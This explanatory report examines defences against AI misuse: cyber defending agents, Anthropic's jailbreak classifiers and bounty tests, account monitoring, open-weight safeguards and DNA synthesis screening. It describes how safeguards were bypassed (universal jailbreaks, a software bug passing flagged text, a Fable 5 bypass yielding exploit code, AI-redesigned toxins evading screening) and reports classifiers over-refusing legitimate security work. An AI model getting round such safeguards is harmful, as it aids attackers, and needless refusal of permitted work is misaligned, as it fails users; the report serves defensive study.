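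Defensive systems are also valuable targets, because they can see and control much of the network. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing machines. In an earlier run, the attacking and defending agents shared a computer, so the attacking agent found the defending agent's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. A defending agent should have its own well-protected machine and only the permissions it needs.

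Finally, an automatic response can shut down something people need. Whether to isolate a machine depends on how likely the alert is to be real, so the base-rate problem matters here too. Suppose that isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work and that an intruder on it would do $50,000 of damage. When 15% of alerts are real, as after the AI investigation in the earlier example, isolating the laptop prevents $7,500 of damage on average, so the system should do it immediately. With the original detector, where only about 0.2% are real, isolation prevents about $95 of damage on average, which is less than it costs. If the machine is a hospital's records server, isolating it might cost $200,000, and an intruder might do $1 million of damage. Isolation would then prevent only $150,000 of damage on average even if 15% of alerts were real, so a person should check the alert before the server is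 isolated.

Attackers could also trigger such responses deliberately. The National Academies warn that adversaries could exploit automated decisions, and someone who wants to close a hospital may only need to make its server look infected. Limiting how many machines the system can isolate without a person's approval would reduce this risk, as would making restrictions expire unless someone renews them. Milder responses, such as Shirudo's temporary shields, also help.

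## Blocking misuse at the AI model

An attacker who uses a commercial AI model has to send every request to the company that runs it. The company can refuse a request, stop an answer partway through or close the account, often before the attacker has reached a victim. Telling a criminal's request from a legitimate one is still the main difficulty.

### Refusal training and classifiers

Developers start by training the model to decline harmful requests. This takes no extra computation when people use the model, and it stops those who simply ask for something dangerous. It is much weaker against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports an automated test in which a Claude model with only its refusal training declined 14% of jailbreak attempts.

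Anthropic therefore added classifiers, which are separate from the main model. Its researchers first write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow. For example, the chemistry rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers use software to reword and translate these examples, then train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

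In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model produced it, and could stop it at any word. With both running, the system refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing.

The poor misuse detector in the earlier example prevented only about 0.3 times as much harm as the good it destroyed. These classifiers do much better on the same assumptions (one malicious request in a hundred, and ten times as much harm from a misuse as good from a legitimate use). They raised refusals by about 82 percentage points for attacks and 0.38 for ordinary requests, so the ratio is:

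(1 ÷ 99) × 10 × (82 ÷ 0.38) ≈ 22

The classifiers' benefits would equal their drawbacks if only about one request in 2,200 were malicious. Requests for help with chemical weapons are probably much rarer than that, but each could do far more than ten times as much harm.

An automated test can't show how well a system withstands people who keep adapting their attacks. Anthropic also invited 405 people to search an earlier prototype for a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a field, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers at many steps and couldn't tell when one was wrong. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

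However, the prototype refused many more ordinary requests than the later version, so the long human test and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced what had looked like another universal jailbreak to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testers therefore need to attack the whole service as well as the classifier.

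### Making classifiers cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the request and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the request. This increased the computation required by half, but checking traffic in two stages then reduced it.

The first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it calculates many internal numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated these numbers. For one mid-sized model, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages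 the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage for closer examination, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

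The table compares the versions Anthropic tested. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
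| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in the extra computing needed to run a model, which Anthropic estimates at about 1% for the final system, down from 23.7%. The size of the drop in wrongly refused requests depends on the comparison. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the drop from the older design in the table is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less.

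The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because testers found so few weaknesses in any version. At the rate in the first row, testers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is hardly evidence of improvement over the third row. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody has reported one for the final system, but that may be partly because of who has tried.

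### The price of a wide safety margin

These low refusal rates come from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Computer security is harder, because defenders do much of the same work as attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into another model. They triggered in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, but the classifiers clearly affected many more people. Those users got an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal.

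Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. The classifiers try to block everything in the first, which includes writing ransomware. They also block the second, which includes developing exploits. In this group, an attack may differ from a legitimate test only in whether the system's owner consented. The third includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 answers many of these requests but refuses a large share. The fourth includes patching known flaws and investigating intrusions, which the classifiers should not block.

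Anthropic blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The extra blocking hindered defenders in particular. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, an IBM security researcher complained that the model refused even to read a blog post, and another found that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Security professionals whose work the classifiers interrupt can apply to Anthropic for less restricted access.

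Even this margin didn't prevent a dispute over the first reported bypass. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

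Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers little. Less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could check it. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more ordinary coding and debugging.

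Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4, based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak becomes less serious on this scale as other tools gain the same abilities. One that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in 2021, before anybody knew of it, would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

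Better classifiers can shrink the safety margin. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the rules with expert advice, generated new examples and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but the model still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous material but gave no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

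The margin may widen again as models improve. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, though it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Researchers could make these choices easier to judge by publishing a curve for each classifier that shows how many harmful requests it misses at each rate of blocking harmless ones.

### Monitoring accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone might ask for a program that collects passwords, then for a way to send files to a remote server, then for help reading a stranger's email. Each request could have an innocent explanation, but together they look like theft. Companies therefore analyse the activity on an account over time as well as single messages.

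Nobody can read millions of conversations, so models summarise them and investigators look for patterns in the summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) explains how its staff combine this with classifiers to find and ban accounts. Monitoring requires keeping records, which reduces users' privacy. For Fable 5 and similarly capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It logs every time an employee looks at the data and says it won't use the data to train new models.

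*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to write malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network. Most of these attackers were therefore using AI to prepare, so a classifier has a chance to stop them before they break in.

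Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the likely harm. The average was 46.8, but accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4. The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. The typical account used 16, and the group with the maximum score of 100, a spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one step of an attack after another with little human direction.

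Monitoring systems should therefore look at how the steps fit together. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks, has no entries for this kind of automation, and Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE. A common vocabulary would help companies warn each other, which matters because a banned user can open another account or go to a competitor. Anthropic passes technical clues and descriptions of attackers' methods to partners in government and industry.

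Attackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account would have cut off the company as well as the attackers, and identity checks on new customers would not have helped.

The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence operations, biological misuse and conventional weapons. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. This makes detectors that rely on signatures less useful, since attackers can now evade each new signature with little effort. In another case, criminals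 who had broken into a software company took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but in these two the attackers had already stolen data.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same month, covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. Its subtitle, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, points to the same trend. Reports that cover several companies' tools are valuable because one company's records don't show what an attacker does after leaving its service.

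### Misuse that companies don't see

A company can only report the misuse it notices. If its classifiers are good at recognising malware and poor at recognising fraud, it will ban many accounts for malware even if fraud is more common. These reports also cover selected cases. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The 67.3% is therefore a share of 832 well-documented accounts, and the share among all malicious users could be quite different.

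Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for riskier work but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose Anthropic banned 100 low-risk and 50 riskier accounts in the first half. If attackers changed nothing, but better detection let Anthropic catch two and a half times as many riskier accounts, it would ban 100 low-risk and 125 riskier accounts in the second half, and the riskier share would be 56%.

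The September report found only one case of misuse involving Fable or the closely related Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards could explain this, but so could limited access, since Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months and Mythos was open only to selected organisations. Attackers may also have avoided Fable because cheaper models were good enough, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

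Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss by having staff open test accounts that behave like attackers' accounts, and counting how many their colleagues catch. They could also compare the results of two independent detection methods. Suppose classifiers find 200 malicious accounts, investigators find 100, and 50 are on both lists. The classifiers caught half of the investigators' 100, so if they caught half of all malicious accounts, there are about 400 in total, and both methods missed 150. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous accounts tend to end up on both lists.

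Even a complete count of malicious accounts wouldn't show how much harm the bans prevented. A banned attacker may give up, lose a week or carry on with another model. If that model has open weights, no company will be monitoring how the attacker uses it.

### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Users can alter an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, so any lasting protection has to come from limits on the model's own knowledge or abilities.

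The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text and 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models that relied on safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

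Filtering still makes a model less useful in related subjects, since a model that knows little about dangerous viruses is less helpful to people developing vaccines against them. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was provided to them, so filtering offers weaker protection when a model can search the web.

Filtering probably suits some dangers better than others. Help with a biological weapon depends partly on specialised facts, which developers can identify and remove. But finding software flaws depends largely on understanding code, and removing that would ruin the model for programmers. Filtering suits image generators better, since developers can leave out sexual pictures, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

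Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge after training. It is much cheaper than training a new model, because the developer only has to adjust a finished model until it does badly on the dangerous subject. But the knowledge often comes back. Casper and colleagues (2025) observed that when outside testers retrained models to undo the best of these methods, the protection lasted only a few hundred steps. Unlearning also tends to remove some useful knowledge.

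The comparison favours filtering, but it is based mostly on small models. Testing filtering properly means training a large model twice, once with the dangerous material and once without, which is slow and expensive. Filters also have to work in many languages and avoid discarding too much ordinary science. A useful experiment would apply both methods to the same larger model, give testers the same budget for retraining, and measure how much ability the model loses under each method in medicine, biology and unrelated subjects.

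Before releasing an open-weight model, developers can also test how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did this in 2025 by training its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own service. Such tests are still uncommon, but they are particularly important for open-weight models because the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

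### How long hosted safeguards buy time

On common benchmarks, open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. If the lag holds, open-weight models will match its abilities between July 2026 and April 2027. A company's refusals, classifiers and bans can therefore keep a new ability from most attackers for less than a year, unless open-weight developers find safeguards that last.

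Blocking no longer gives defenders extra time to prepare when other models already have the same ability. In Anthropic's tests, other models found the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Blocking Fable 5 from finding such flaws inconveniences defenders and does little to stop a determined attacker.

The lag is only a rough guide. Benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are, since these models could do worse on long, messy tasks such as a real intrusion. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could run classifiers and ban accounts as a closed model's developer can. Hosted safeguards can therefore remain useful against casual misuse after an open-weight model has caught up.

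Companies can also try to lengthen the lag by preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The competitor can then release the new model without safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers therefore screen for distillation as well as for hacking and biology.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. If they use an early model to find flaws and patch them within weeks, even three months helps a lot. But Guo and colleagues report that deploying a patch in hospital systems took 471 days on average, which is longer than every estimate of the delay. At that speed, an attacker with an open-weight model could still exploit a flaw in a hospital more than three months after the longest estimated delay had ended.

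## Defending against biological weapons

AI companies restrict help with biology more tightly than help with most other subjects, although nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that used AI. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which someone hid which country they were in and tried to get Claude to help make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. How dangerous such requests are depends on how much the answers would help.

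### How much AI adds

The largest laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It followed 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

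The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

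So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance.

We can also learn little from the trial about later models. In 2025 the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices struggled to get accurate ones. Models have improved a great deal since then. They may also reduce the need for manual skill, which was a large part of what the trial measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly.

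Chan and colleagues think someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly work faster. A state programme might gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter to a group that already has skilled staff and good facilities.

Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be in real life. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A novice working outside the study would therefore probably fail more often than these participants, with or without AI.

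AI helps much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best work. An agent that plans the work itself would close some of that gap.

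The difference between these two results is a reason to concentrate on the physical steps, where AI has helped least. But some researchers think the laboratory trials understate the danger. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis according to which hands-on skill is a smaller barrier than most people assume. A new trial could test this by using current models and recruiting biology graduates as well as novices. It should also start with a larger pilot, since the experts Hong and colleagues surveyed greatly overestimated how many people would finish.

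### Checking DNA orders

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to turn the design into physical DNA or RNA. Many laboratories buy theirs from companies that make it to order. These companies can check orders and refuse dangerous ones, a practice called synthesis screening. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations began working on screening after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002.

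The company first checks the order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the match is close enough, the order gets further review. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but the same order from an unknown buyer would be alarming.

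Companies that screen DNA orders can tolerate more false positives than AI companies that use classifiers to screen requests. Suppose a DNA supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of which is malicious, and its software flags 1% of the harmless ones. If each review takes two hours, the supplier needs about 2,000 hours of work a year, or roughly one full-time employee. Customers already wait days for their DNA, so a short review adds little delay, whereas an AI company has to decide about millions of requests within seconds.

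The checks have often failed. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material that suppliers should have withheld, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. Better software would solve only part of this problem, because a thorough customer check should also have raised doubts.

Screening DNA orders is harder to organise because customers don't want to reveal valuable designs, and a complete public list of dangerous sequences would itself be a hazard. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders against such a list without revealing either to the other side. Its developers hope that a free service will encourage governments to regulate, since a country would no longer put its own companies at a disadvantage by requiring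 screening.

### Can screening recognise AI-designed proteins?

Screening tools look for resemblance to known hazards, but AI can design proteins that nobody has seen before. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how a team led by the company tested whether this was a problem. The team used freely available AI tools to produce thousands of redesigned versions of a known toxin, entirely on a computer. Most of them might have got past the screening systems that DNA companies used.

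The team kept the discovery quiet while it worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix, as security researchers do with software flaws. The work took ten months, and the repaired software went to DNA companies around the world. The resulting paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), reports that the repairs greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work.

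Suppliers also need to recognise short pieces of a dangerous sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four repaired tools on pieces of 5,505 sequences, nearly all of them AI redesigns. Two tools robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

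The result is encouraging, although the test was somewhat easy. Wittmann and colleagues used only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the test can't show how well the tools would detect the designs they had missed. The team also included people from companies that make the tools. However, separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current AI tools have trouble producing designs unfamiliar enough to evade the repaired software that still work.

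That protection will weaken as protein design improves. *Beyond sequence similarity* recommends predicting what a protein does, whether or not it resembles a known threat. Screening by function could also reduce false positives, since existing tools flag some harmless genes just because they come from a dangerous organism. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such system is ready for use, and they don't know whether function can be predicted from a piece of 50 nucleotides. The screener may also need to consider the rest of the order and the customer.

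AI developers could help by marking what their tools produce. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a prototype watermark that Google DeepMind has built for AI-designed proteins. A supplier that found the watermark would know which tool had made the design and could ask the tool's developer about it. But a missing watermark would prove nothing, since an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one.

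Research on screening is dual-use because a detailed account of what the software misses would help an attacker. Wittmann and colleagues published their overall results but share the sequences and each tool's decisions only with people who apply for access. Other researchers can still check the work, and suppliers learn which improvements they need.

### What the law requires

Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules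 take full effect in October 2027. A buyer who breaks them can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, will write the screening standards and test both the software and the suppliers, who previously mostly vouched for themselves.

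Independent testing is probably the most valuable change, given how many suppliers failed the earlier test. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the Stanford biologist Drew Endy doubts the money will come. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it.

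The largest gap is that a company selling only to privately funded customers can ignore the policy and save the cost of screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because competitors that don't screen can charge less.

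National law can't cover a worldwide market, but *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation, as the United States has. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

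*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) repeats the targets that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough guide, if 90% of the suppliers that screen would catch a dangerous order, then 72% of all suppliers would catch it (0.8 × 0.9). If somebody approached three suppliers at random, there would be a 98% chance that at least one caught the order. This helps only if that supplier reports it, so the reporting rule matters as much as the refusals.

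### Noticing an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the sooner health authorities notice an outbreak, the more they can do about it. Most tests look for one pathogen, so somebody has to suspect that pathogen first. Metagenomic sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in a source such as a city's wastewater, nasal swabs, or the waste from aircraft toilets. Software then sorts the fragments by organism and looks for known threats, signs of genetic engineering, or an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week.

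AI could help classify fragments that don't match any known organism. Designed proteins could also make the samples easier to analyze by capturing a particular biological agent, so that more of it is available to detect (*Protein design, generative AI and biological security*).

Detecting a virus in sewage is difficult because nearly all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mostly bacteria. *Inferring the Sensitivity of Wastewater Metagenomic Sequencing for Pathogen Early Detection* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) combined sequencing data from four studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. It estimated that when 1% of the population caught covid in a week, between about 0.4 and 240 of every billion fragments sequenced came from the virus, depending on the study.

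This roughly 600-fold range greatly affects cost. If the software needs 100 fragments to recognise a threat, a laboratory would have to read about 400 million fragments in the best of these studies and about 260 billion in the worst. Grimm and colleagues think that laboratory methods and sewer design explain much of the variation. A useful experiment would therefore be to divide one sample between several laboratories and compare the results. This could lower costs more than a better algorithm would.

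Laboratories can also enrich a sample by using molecular bait to pull out chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that enrichment would cut the yearly cost by a factor of 24 to 29 for a system meant to detect a virus like covid before one person in 10,000 had caught it. But the bait works only on viruses similar to those it was made for, and it may make the system worse at finding an unexpected one. A monitoring programme would probably need to sequence samples both with and without enrichment.

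If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the virus, instead of one in 100, gives about 20 more days of warning. Hospitals could use that time to prepare, and vaccine developers could start work. The warning is much less useful if officials spend those 20 days deciding whether to believe it, so governments should agree in advance which results will trigger which actions.

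### From a protein design to a medicine

Once scientists have identified a pathogen, AI can help them design something to stop it, such as a protein that binds to the surface of a virus and prevents it from entering cells. Researchers have already designed such proteins for influenza and for the virus that causes covid.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

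A success rate of 11% is already useful, because a laboratory can test many designs. Kaelber puts the best rate at about one in a thousand in 2022 and about half in 2025. The table shows how many designs a laboratory would need to test to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, assuming each design succeeds or fails independently.

| Share of designs that bind | Designs to test |
|---|---|
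| 0.1% (best in 2022, according to Kaelber) | 2,995 |
| 11% (OpenAI, 2026) | 26 |
| 50% (best in 2025, according to Kaelber) | 5 |

The rates were measured on different targets, so they don't show that OpenAI's models are worse than the specialised tools of 2025. Most of the successes may also have been on easy targets, in which case a difficult virus would need many more tests. Still, finding a binder no longer takes a large laboratory years of work.

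Designing a protein that binds to a virus is only the first step in making a medicine. The protein has to bind firmly to a site where it disables the virus, without binding to anything important in the human body or provoking a harmful immune reaction. It also has to last long enough to work, reach the infected tissue, and remain effective as the virus mutates. Developers then need to test it in animals and people and manufacture it in large quantities. Most of this work takes far longer than the design.

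Vaccines have the same problem. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. An instant design would have shortened those eleven months by less than a week. AI can still improve the design. Chan and colleagues describe a model that produced more stable versions of a protein from H5N1 bird flu, and stable proteins of this kind can make better vaccines.

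Researchers would have to work on the slower steps of vaccine development to save months. They could take candidate vaccines for each major family of viruses through early safety trials before any outbreak, leaving only final adjustments. AI could also help predict which candidates will be hard to manufacture or likely to cause side effects, so developers could drop them before paying for a trial. A benchmark that scored AI on these predictions would be more relevant to pandemic defence than one that only counted how many molecules bind to their target.

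### Protection against any airborne pathogen

A good air filter removes particles that carry a virus, whether the virus is old, new or engineered. Ventilation dilutes the particles with outdoor air, and ultraviolet light can inactivate many of the microbes that remain. Close-fitting masks protect people who have to keep working near others. These measures limit the harm AI misuse could do, though they need little AI themselves.

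The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, gives a rough idea of the benefit:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

Here the dose increases with how much infectious material people in the room exhale and how long the person stays, and it is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. The table uses invented doses of 0.1 for a short visit with an infected person and 2 for a long one.

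| Supply of clean air | Short visit | Long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 86% |
| 3 times normal | 3% | 49% |
| 6 times normal | 2% | 28% |

Cleaner air reduces the risk of infection on a short visit almost in proportion to how much cleaner the air is, but it reduces the risk of a long stay by much less. The model assumes that the air in the room is fully mixed, so it overstates the protection for someone talking to an infected person face to face.

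Clean air's effect on an epidemic depends on how many buildings have it. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others, and clean air prevents 60% of infections in the buildings that have it. If half of all infections would normally happen in those buildings, each person still infects 1.4 others and the epidemic keeps growing. If four-fifths would happen there, the number falls to about 1.04, and one more modest measure would stop the growth. Better filters therefore matter less than cheap ones that schools, offices and care homes will install and maintain.

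### Where to spend the effort

Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks the cornerstone of defence is "the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know". In his view, AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but it can't invent a wholly new one, and nobody can make a virus without access to the biological supply chain. He concludes that the threat is similar enough to natural pandemics and older biological weapons for the same defences to work. He doubts that strengthening chatbot safeguards or slowing development of the most advanced general models would do much to prevent biological threats, because the key design tools are specialised biological models.

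This part of his argument has good support. Specialised models mostly process genetic sequences or protein structures, so developers can't simply train them to refuse a harmful request. Many are also beyond anyone's control. An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that 61.5% of the leading biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

But attackers need help with more than design. A novice also has to plan the work, choose materials and find out why an experiment failed, and general models are much better suited to helping with these tasks than specialised ones. Classifiers on general models may stop a lone amateur even if they do little to stop a state programme. How much to spend on them depends on whether an amateur or a state seems more likely to cause a catastrophe.

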